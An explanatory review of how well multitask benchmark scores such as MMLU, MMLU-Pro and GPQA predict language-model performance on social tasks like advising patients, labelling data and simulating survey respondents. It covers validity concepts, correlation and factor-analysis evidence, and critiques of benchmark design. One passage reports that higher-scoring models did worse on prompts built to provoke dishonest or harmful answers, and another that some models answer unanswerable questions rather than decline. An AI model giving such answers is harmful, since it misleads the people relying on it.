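# How well multitask benchmark results predict large language model reliability on specialised social tasks

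## What multitask benchmarks measure and what counts as a social task

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. This ability also lets it answer questions, hold a conversation or sort documents. Developers and buyers compare these models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. A multitask benchmark draws items from many subjects or skills and usually combines the results into one average score.

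Much of the work people then give these models looks little like the test, such as advising patients, sorting political posts for a research team, standing in for survey respondents, or haggling over a price. Whether the average score is evidence about such work depends on transfer, the degree to which results on one test predict results on a different task.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

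*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) breaks a benchmark down into inputs, desired outputs and a method of assessing performance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, starts one step earlier, with the "phenomenon" the makers want to measure. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the stored one. Researchers observe only the matches and have to infer that they reflect reasoning.

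*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the benchmark on which most later multitask tests are based. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. To score a model, the tester gives it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and the new question. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the tester takes the most probable letter as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on average. Non-specialists hired online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using educated guesses where exam data were missing.

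OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged 43.9% in that first round, but its subject scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It did little better than chance on moral scenarios and professional law.

By 2024 the leading models were all scoring 86% to 87% on MMLU, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the test as *MMLU-Pro* to separate them. They removed 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models answered correctly. They added science problems from other sources, used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options, and had experts check the result. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, most with ten options, so a guess succeeds about one time in ten. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program then searches the text for a phrase such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. If the program finds none, it picks an option at random, so a model can lose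 marks for phrasing alone. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo was one point on MMLU and nine on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o scored 72.6% overall, with 79.2% in psychology and 51.0% in law.

GPQA is narrower and harder, and it contains no social subjects. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it consists of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not help. Experts in the relevant field got 65%, while skilled people from outside it got 34% after more than half an hour each online. The version in common use, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

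BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks, rather than exam questions, from a larger collection called BIG-Bench. Earlier models had scored below the average human rater on these tasks. Wang and colleagues describe them as hard synthetic tasks. One task is to work out who holds which object after a series of swaps.

Part of a model's score on a multiple-choice test comes from the format itself. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They took groups of questions about the same passage, combined all the answer options into one list, and had each model match every question to its answer. This should lower a model's score only if the model had been eliminating implausible options rather than recognising the right answer. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the strongest of eleven models lost 3 points and the weakest lost 24. The models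 answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so none of these are top scores. A patient describing a symptom supplies no list of options, so points gained by elimination are unlikely to carry over to that kind of conversation.

### Where top scores stand in late 2026

The best models now score close to the maximum on these tests. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that current models score above 90% on MMLU. On Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* leaderboard of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 92.38%, and the model in fiftieth place had 86.04%. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3% and the model in third place has 95.3%, a difference of about two questions. Vals AI no longer runs either test on new models, because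 top scores leave too little room to tell models apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a general pattern in which tests meant to be challenging for years now saturate within months.

Evaluators also average scores in different ways. Vals AI averages the 14 subject scores of MMLU-Pro, so a small subject counts as much as a large one. Hendrycks and colleagues computed accuracy over all MMLU questions, which gives large subjects more weight. When fifty models score within seven points of each other, the choice of averaging method can change their order.

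### Four kinds of social task

A specialised social task is one that takes place in a particular setting and depends for its success on understanding, representing, advising or dealing with people. A psychology question in MMLU-Pro is not a social task in this sense, although it is about people, because the model only picks a letter and does not have to consider anyone's circumstances or reactions.

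Some of these tasks require understanding and dealing with people directly, such as working out what someone believes or feels, negotiating, or calming an angry customer. Success depends on what the other person does next, which an answer key cannot specify in advance.

Simulating people is a different kind of social task. A researcher might have a model answer a questionnaire as a retired farmer would, or as a thousand different voters would, and the model usually needs to reproduce the pattern of answers across the group. If 60% of a group favour a policy, a model that answers "in favour" every time is right about most individuals but overstates the group's support by 40 percentage points.

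Labelling social data means assigning categories to text or other records, such as whether a post is offensive or which side of a dispute it takes. The standard is the judgement of human coders, who often disagree. Stoltz and colleagues argue that social scientists who label data with models must validate the results on their own material, whatever the benchmarks show.

The last kind of social task is advising people where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine, law or a personal crisis. A model with a good average score may still, in rare cases, tell someone having a heart attack to go home. The outcome also depends on what the person thinks to mention and what they do with the advice.

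A task's group depends on how its output is used. Recognising emotion is labelling when a researcher counts angry posts in an archive, but it is dealing with people when the model has to reply to someone who wrote an angry post. Few benchmarks of any type closely resemble either situation. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

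### Three things a score might predict

A claim that benchmark scores "predict" performance on a social task can mean that they predict the ranking (which model will be best), the level (how well a model will do) or the failures (which cases it will get wrong). A hospital needs the ranking to choose between two models and the level to decide whether to use the better one at all. If it wants a nurse to check the doubtful answers, it needs to know something about the failures.

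Benchmark results can predict which model will do best on another test without predicting how accurate models will be. GPT-4o had the top score on both MMLU and the newer MMLU-Pro, but MMLU scores greatly overestimated accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which was 16% to 33% lower.

Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ sharply in how often they answer questions that have no correct answer. In another part of their study, Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to two of every five questions, told the models that "none" was a permitted response, and counted how often each model answered the unanswerable questions anyway. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 75.0% and 75.3% on the questions that still had correct answers, but Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable questions and Flash-Lite answered 70%.

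### Validity

Psychologists developed a vocabulary for such problems long before language models existed, because they also test things nobody can observe directly. An imaginary benchmark of the ability to read emotions can serve as an example.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A test has little construct validity if models can score well by spotting exclamation marks. Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with or predict an outcome outside the test, such as how often callers to a support line feel that the model understood them. It is usually called predictive validity when the outcome is in the future.

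Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability. Discriminant validity means that they agree much less with scores on tests of something else. If an emotion benchmark ranks models exactly as an algebra test does, it may be measuring general ability rather than anything specific to emotion. Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting where the model will be used. A test made of single, tidy sentences that spell out the emotion would have less ecological validity than one made of long, rambling and partly sarcastic exchanges.

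Bean and colleagues treat all of these as ways of assessing construct validity. It is useful here to consider criterion validity separately, because a score could in principle predict success on a social task without measuring any social ability. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in their review offered any evidence of construct validity.

### Correlation, and what a high one can miss

Researchers usually report agreement between two tests as a correlation across models. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. With x for a model's score on one test, y for its score on the other, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages,

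r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient, r, lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when all the points lie on a rising line, wherever that line is. If every model scores 30 points lower on the social task than on the benchmark, r is still 1, so a high r does not guarantee high scores on the social task.

The square of the correlation coefficient, r², is the share of the variation in one set of scores explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. Even a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, because r² is then 0.49.

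Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. If no two models tie, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Consider five models whose order on a benchmark and on a social task differs only at the top.

| Model | Benchmark rank | Social task rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
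| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Anyone who chose by the benchmark would pick A even though B is the better model for the job, yet most readers would take 0.9 as excellent agreement. If D and E had changed places instead, ρ would also be 0.9, but the choice would have been correct. ρ also doesn't measure how much worse A is than B, because ranks discard the distance between them, which might be half a point or twenty.

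The same pattern appears in real data. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled the answer options on QuALITY, the rank correlation between the two formats was 0.97 across eleven models. The top-ranked model stayed the same, but gpt-oss-120b dropped from seventh to ninth, even though the questions and correct answers were the same.

Correlations also depend on which models are included. The 138 models on the Vals AI list for MMLU-Pro score from 30% to 92%, and across a range that wide, almost any two tests of language ability will correlate to some extent. The top ten are within three points of each other, so small chance differences in score can reorder them, and the correlation may largely disappear. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. It matters because buyers mostly choose among models near the top.

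### The 2023 evaluations of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months two groups had run it through large collections of existing tests. Their results are out of date for current models, but they were early evidence of how much a general-purpose model's performance can vary between tasks.

Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, found that ChatGPT beat earlier models without task-specific training on 9 of 13 datasets. It averaged 63.41% across ten categories of reasoning in the revised version of the paper (64.33% in the first), and they called it an unreliable reasoner. It was better at deduction than induction and poor at chaining several steps together. It also hallucinated, making statements that could not be verified from the source text. Follow-up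 prompts improved its summaries by 8% on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

The first version reports that ChatGPT judged scientific claims about Covid-19 with 92.0% accuracy and social claims about it with 73.3%. Each task had only 30 to 200 items, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) went further into subjective material in *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none*. They compared ChatGPT with the best dedicated model for each of 25 tasks and expressed the shortfall as a percentage of the dedicated model's score. ChatGPT trailed on all 25, by 25.5% on average. The average shortfall was 52.6% on the eight emotion-related tasks and 12.8% on the other seventeen.

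Five of the eight emotion tasks use the same dataset, GoEmotions, in which the model must choose among 28 categories for Reddit comments. Counting that dataset once, in its plain version, lowers the average emotion shortfall to about 40%, still three times that of the other tasks. The dedicated models also had an advantage because they had learned from the labels of the people whose judgements they had to match. The shortfall was much smaller on some other social tasks, at 7.2% for detecting aggression and 16.3% for detecting the stance of a tweet. Harder tasks tended to show larger shortfalls (Pearson correlation 0.46), but difficulty accounted for only 21% of the variation (r² = 0.21).

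Kocoń and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a more advanced model that scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. It did better than ChatGPT on three tasks of literal meaning, by up to 9.9 points, but worse on the two emotion tasks they gave it, so anyone choosing by general ability would have picked the wrong model for those two. However, access limits kept the comparison to five tasks, and a different prompt had raised ChatGPT's score on one of the emotion tasks by 14.8 points. The reversal may therefore be due as much to prompt wording as to the models.

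## The view that general capability carries over to new tasks

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common, so GPT-4's poor results on two emotion tasks were an exception. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

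Supporters of this view conclude that models differ mainly in one broad ability, and that a new task will probably draw on it too. On this view, a clinic that has never tried any model on its own patients' messages should expect the model with the better broad scores to do better. Psychologists reason about people in a similar way. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that the part the tests have in common predicts job performance, education and health. This is true even though the tests contain no actual work.

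The claim is about average ability and rank, so even if it is true, a higher-scoring model may still answer some patients unsafely, and the best model available may not be good enough to use.

### How principal component analysis finds a common factor

Principal component analysis replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

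1. Put the benchmarks on the same scale. Subtract each benchmark's average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. Give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. Choose the weights that make these sums differ as much as possible between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. The resulting sum is the first principal component.
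4. Find further components in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
5. Divide the variance of the first component by the number of benchmarks, which is also the total variance. The result is the share of all the variation that the first component carries.

Suppose that three benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8. No benchmark stands out, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is

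(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 7.8 / 3 = 2.6

The three 1s are the variances of the benchmarks, and each of the three correlations counts twice. The total variance is 3, so the first component, with a variance of 2.6, accounts for 87% of it. The other two components have a variance of 0.2 each, or about 7% of the total.

If k benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component accounts for [1 + (k − 1)r]/k of the variance. Even with three uncorrelated benchmarks, that share is 33%. At the same correlation, smaller sets of benchmarks give larger shares. When r is 0.8, for example, the share is 90% with two benchmarks and 82% with twelve, so percentages from studies that use different numbers of benchmarks are not directly comparable.

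The same arithmetic shows why a broad average could help predict performance on a new task. If a fourth task also correlates at 0.8 with each of the three benchmarks, it correlates with their average at 2.4/√7.8, or about 0.86, so the average predicts it better than any single benchmark does. However, the analysis covers only the benchmarks in the table, so it can't show whether the fourth task does correlate at 0.8.

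### One general factor or several

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The published version uses scores downloaded in March 2024. Many of the 3,862 models were near-copies of one another, so the researchers cut the sample to 591 to avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly. Less strict cuts, which kept 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

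Ilić and Gignac compared these models on twelve tests, nine of them made from MMLU questions. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. They then used factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, models only the variation that tests share. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The choice of method also affects this figure, since principal component analysis of the same correlations would give at least 75%.

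Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. That model did not fit the data, and they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found a less unified picture in 29 models, most from 2020 to 2022. Scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests, had an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variation. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), a trade-off that a single average would hide.

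Two of the HELM tasks involve labelling social data. Detecting toxic comments was related mainly to the reasoning factor, while judging whether film reviews were positive was related to comprehension and had a slightly negative link to reasoning. A researcher choosing a model would therefore have needed a different score for each task. However, the three-factor model fitted poorly, as expected with 29 language models and 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests included no pure next-word prediction, which probably explains part of the disagreement with their results.

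Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the exercise with 156 models and ten current benchmarks, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. They then asked whether this factor extended to very different tests. Their NeuroCognition benchmark adapts three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a grid of patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning.

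Across ten models, average scores on NeuroCognition correlated at 0.86 with average scores on eleven standard benchmarks. This is better evidence for transfer than a factor analysis, because NeuroCognition's tests look nothing like an exam. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The standard benchmarks also barely predicted scores on the pattern grids when the models saw them as images, with a correlation of just 0.09.

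### Evidence from newer models

The most direct use of the general factor is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Few models have been tested on all 41, so Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty by comparing the scores of models tested on more than one. If the same models score lower on one benchmark than on another, the one with lower scores is harder, and a good result on it raises a model's index by more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method.

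According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this single number reproduces the models' actual scores very well. The main pattern left over is "Claudiness", a profile that sets Anthropic's Claude models apart from the rest. Buyers therefore have more reason to be careful with the index when choosing between a Claude model and a rival than when choosing between two similar models.

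Mixing old and new models widens the range of ability, which inflates the correlations, as Epoch AI warns about its own figures. Krakauer measured this effect with 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90% of the variance. After he removed the part of each score that the release date predicted, the first component still explained 77%, and the average correlation was 0.71. Models that were good for their time on one test were usually good for their time on the others. People mostly choose between models of about the same age, so the 77% figure is more relevant to them.

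Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. Among models from that date on, the first component explained 64% of the variance on four benchmarks. That analysis includes only four models, too few to show a trend, and the data end in December 2025.

### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law describes how performance improves as developers use more computation for training. Finding one normally requires training the same kind of model at several sizes, which is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed a cheaper method that uses models other people have already trained.

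They collected eight benchmark scores for each of 77 models from 21 model families. The first principal component carried nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three carried about 97%. They then used a model's scores on those three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃, to predict its accuracy on some other task:

accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The β weights measure how much each component matters for the task, and α adjusts for the task's difficulty. Ruan and colleagues estimated these numbers from the 47 weaker models and checked the predictions on the 30 stronger ones. The tasks included some, such as unscrambling words, on which earlier researchers thought ability appeared suddenly and unpredictably. The predictions were accurate, much more so than those based on training computation.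 Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and the formulas remained accurate for 20 newer models released by that September.

The method also worked for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Results from much weaker models accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Programming ability weighed heavily in that prediction, so a plain average of all the benchmarks would not have been the best predictor.

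Unlike a correlation, an observational scaling law predicts the level of performance as well as the ranking. But its weights differ for every task, and estimating them requires testing a number of models on that task. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough. The method can't make predictions for a social task until some models have been tested on it.

### Predicting which answers people prefer

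The studies so far predict one set of test scores from another. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) instead compares benchmark scores with people's opinions of the answers. It covers four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, released in 2023. Paid annotators compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations, and at least three people judged each pair.

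For most kinds of request, people preferred the models that scored higher on 160 benchmarks. The best predictors of preference included MMLU's questions on nutrition, sociology and college computer science. Social-IQA, a test about everyday social situations, was among the weakest, so a benchmark's subject was a poor guide to how well it predicted people's preferences.

Important exceptions included safety and prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse. Benchmark scores also had no clear relationship with preferences on language assistance, a category that included making a complaint about a parking space sound friendlier.

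Schaeffer and colleagues then predicted each model's human ratings from the other three models, and the predictions came close. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the four models belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so anything that improves with size will correlate with everything else that does. Two unrelated rankings of four models also have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical. And people's preference for an answer doesn't show that it is correct, which matters a great deal when they ask for medical advice.

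In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared model scores on ARC-AGI, a narrower test presented as a measure of intelligence itself, with rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on ARC-AGI's abstract visual puzzles were often not the ones people preferred. Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure average performance over a wide range of tasks rather than look for a hidden quality called intelligence. Their mathematical reason is that testing on n related tasks tightens the guarantee about performance on a new one by a factor of roughly √n.

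This argument for multitask benchmarks does not depend on a general factor, but its guarantee covers only new tasks from the same range as the old ones. Professional law and college chemistry exams plausibly come from the same range, but it is much less clear that an exam and a conversation with an angry customer do.

### Why rankings may be more stable than scores

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt as a critic who thinks benchmarks are broken but fixable. Hardt and his colleagues defend benchmarks as a way to rank models. Small changes to a test can greatly change every model's score, but in older fields such as image recognition, the ranking usually stayed the same.

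Language models fit this pattern less well. Developers train their models on different material, some of which closely resembles particular tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this explains the poorer fit, since one model family may seem better than another just because it was trained more on the test task. Two benchmarks can then disagree about which model is better because each favours the model trained more on its task.

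Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this explanation by giving every model the same preparation. They first ranked 61 fairly small models on each of 24 benchmarks without extra training. Then they briefly trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using practice examples from that benchmark, and ranked the models again. This required 1,464 trained copies.

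They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before the extra training to 0.76 after it. If ties are ignored, this means two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better 76% of the time before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of variance explained by the first principal component rose from 70% to 86%.

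*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement with a method that needs no practice examples. The method brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together.

These results are most useful to someone who plans to train a model further for a particular job. The lower figure, 0.52, is more relevant to an organisation that uses a model without further training, which some commercial providers make difficult. The benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice, and although they included Social-IQA, none required a model to hold a conversation.

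### Objections to the general factor

A common factor in test scores could come from the size of the models, the data they share, or the benchmarks researchers chose, rather than from an ability.

Model size clearly plays a part. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In a linear fit, size explains 29% of the variation in the factor, which leaves most of it to other causes. Defenders of the view can also reply that the cause does not matter for prediction, because if larger models are better at everything, they should also be better at the new task.

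If that reply is right, a benchmark score adds little for anyone who already knows the model's size. Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that scores do add information, since their components predicted performance better than either size or training computation. Developers also keep the size of many leading models secret, so a benchmark score may be the best substitute available.

The objection about shared data is harder to answer. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, and models that absorb more of it may improve on every test it covers. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the rankings agreed more when all the models had equal practice, so uneven preparation seems to hide the common factor rather than create it. Their experiment does not show what happens on tasks that internet text covers poorly, such as private conversations between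 nurses and patients.

Ilić and Gignac concede that their narrow choice of tests may have inflated the general factor. Their health questions and their law and ethics questions correlated at 0.98, so the two sets rank models almost identically. Broader collections of tests still show substantial agreement, with Epoch AI reporting a median correlation of 0.68 across categories. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 models, reports that leaderboard averages also contain a good deal of measurement noise. Models with close scores therefore remain hard to rank even if the general factor is real.

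The deepest disagreement is about what the correlations mean, and it is over a century old. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explains why mental test scores correlate. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that scores would correlate without a general ability if each test drew on many small skills and the tests shared some of them.

If Spearman's account holds for language models, their ranking on almost any demanding task should follow their general ranking, whereas Thomson's account predicts this only to the extent that the task uses the same skills as the benchmarks. Advising a patient, for example, takes medical knowledge and clear writing, which existing benchmarks test to some extent, but also noticing what the patient has left out, which they hardly test. Factor analysis of existing benchmarks cannot show how much each skill matters. That requires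 scores on the social tasks themselves, such as those from SimBench, which tests how well models simulate people's answers.

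## The view that a score speaks only for the items it samples

Critics of general benchmarks think there is reason for doubt even before anyone has collected scores on social tasks. Their argument runs as follows.

1. A benchmark is a limited set of items that somebody took from particular sources.
2. To claim that it measures a general ability, its makers have to define the ability and choose items that represent it.
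3. Most benchmark makers do neither adequately.
4. So a benchmark score does not, by itself, support a claim about a distant social task.

On this view, an MMLU score of 90% measures how a model did on MMLU's questions and may indicate how it would do on others from the same sources, but it is no reason for a clinic to expect the model to advise patients well. Critics can hold this view without expecting the model to advise them badly.

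### The museum that claimed to hold everything

The best-known version of the argument is in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Its rooms contain arbitrary groups of things, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

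Raji and colleagues compare this museum to benchmarks that people treat as tests of general ability. Their main cases are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a language test from 2018. As Stoltz and colleagues explain, a GLUE score is the average of a model's results on nine existing datasets. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, whether a Wikipedia paragraph contains the answer to a question, and how similar two sentences are. Researchers largely used the datasets that were available, and nobody derived the tasks from a theory of what understanding language involves.

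Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing systems on a well-defined task. They object when developers advertise a top score as evidence of general ability, and when a whole field works towards the score. They also recommend other methods, such as audits, adversarial tests and error analysis.

A benchmark is a limited sample, but limited samples often support broad conclusions. A poll of a thousand voters can be a good guide to the views of millions because the pollster knows who the voters are and can draw from all of them. Nobody has a list of all the situations that call for moral judgement or an understanding of language, so benchmark makers can't sample in this way. Adding questions doesn't solve the problem. On a test of 900 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way, but that margin covers only further questions of the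 same kind.

It also seems right to demand a definition when the claim is about an ability. Unless someone has said whether "social understanding" includes noticing sarcasm, nobody can tell whether a test without sarcasm has left something out.

### How well benchmark makers define and sample

Raji and colleagues argued from a few prominent cases, so the review by Bean and colleagues gives a better idea of how common the problems are. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. In a check on 50 papers, it wrongly excluded one of the nine that people would have kept. A team of 29 specialists then read the 522 papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each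 paper's definitions, items, scoring and claims.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The makers define the ability | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among those with one) | 47.8% |
| All items come from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Some items come from readily available datasets | 27.0% |
| The makers chose at least some items to cover a range set out in advance | 55.2% |
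| The makers drew at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| The makers report uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

These figures only partly support the critics. Most benchmark makers defined what they were measuring, and more than half made some effort to cover it. But about half of the definitions are contested, and few tested whether the differences between models could be due to chance.

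The percentages are also rough. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. They agreed in 49% of cases on whether a definition was contested, and in 54% on whether there was a definition at all, which is barely better than chance for a yes-or-no question. The low agreement may partly be the papers' fault, since a clear definition should be easy to spot.

According to the review's appendix, only 23 papers compared their benchmark with something closer to real use, as a researcher might compare a medical exam with helping doctors in practice. This is the most useful number for the question of transfer. The main text puts the share of papers that compared their results with a more realistic setting at 31.2%, but that figure seems to include 119 papers whose benchmark the reviewers already considered realistic.

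The reviewers also found that the claims in 435 papers were consistent with the papers' own definitions, and that those in 18 were not. So benchmark makers seem to overclaim less often than one might expect from the critics' argument. The people who later use an exam score probably draw conclusions from it about distant social tasks more often than the benchmark makers do.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

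1. Define the ability precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and score its parts separately.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else. If the test demands a strict answer format, for example, check how many marks models lose to the format alone.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. Exams that forbid calculators use convenient numbers, so a model's score on them won't predict its arithmetic with awkward ones.
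4. State the limitations of any dataset taken from an earlier test.
5. Check for contamination and keep a held-out set.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from the ability in question or from something else.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure and how it relates to real applications.

They apply this list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and conclude that it is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic. The same score can therefore be stronger evidence for a narrow claim than for a broad one.

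### Who decides what is wrong in MMLU's moral scenarios

The gap between narrow and broad claims is wider for MMLU's moral scenarios. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* lists 895 of these questions, more than three times the average for an MMLU subject, so they weigh heavily in any score computed over all the questions.

*Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) gives an example in which the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one scenario and in the suburbs in the other. The model must say in which scenarios, if any, the narrator does something "clearly morally wrong" by ordinary American standards as of 2020. The four options cover every combination of wrong and not wrong, and the correct answer is that only the suburban driving is wrong.

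Stoltz and colleagues ask whose morality this is. The questions come from ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, wrote the short scenarios. Each worker described one situation in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. The longer scenarios came from Reddit. MMLU probably uses the short ones, since the racetrack example is only a sentence long.

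Other workers then judged the scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those on which the judges disagreed too much. The people involved were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. The details are unclear, but Stoltz and colleagues understand that five to seven people judged each scenario at first and ten workers in India later checked the labels. They also understand that a clear-cut item needed 95% agreement, so with seven judges or fewer, all had to agree.

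Stoltz and colleagues doubt that so few judges can represent a "general" moral faculty, if one exists. A calculation supports their doubt. If 70% of the public would call an act wrong, five people picked at random will all call it wrong about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Some disputed acts could therefore enter the test as clear-cut ones.

The choice of scenarios is probably a bigger limitation than the number of judges. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They also assumed that each text contained everything relevant, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have good reason to. These choices make sense for a test with an answer key, but they remove much of what makes moral judgement difficult in social work. Patients near the end of life may well ask about mercy killing, and people seeking advice often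 leave out the most important fact.

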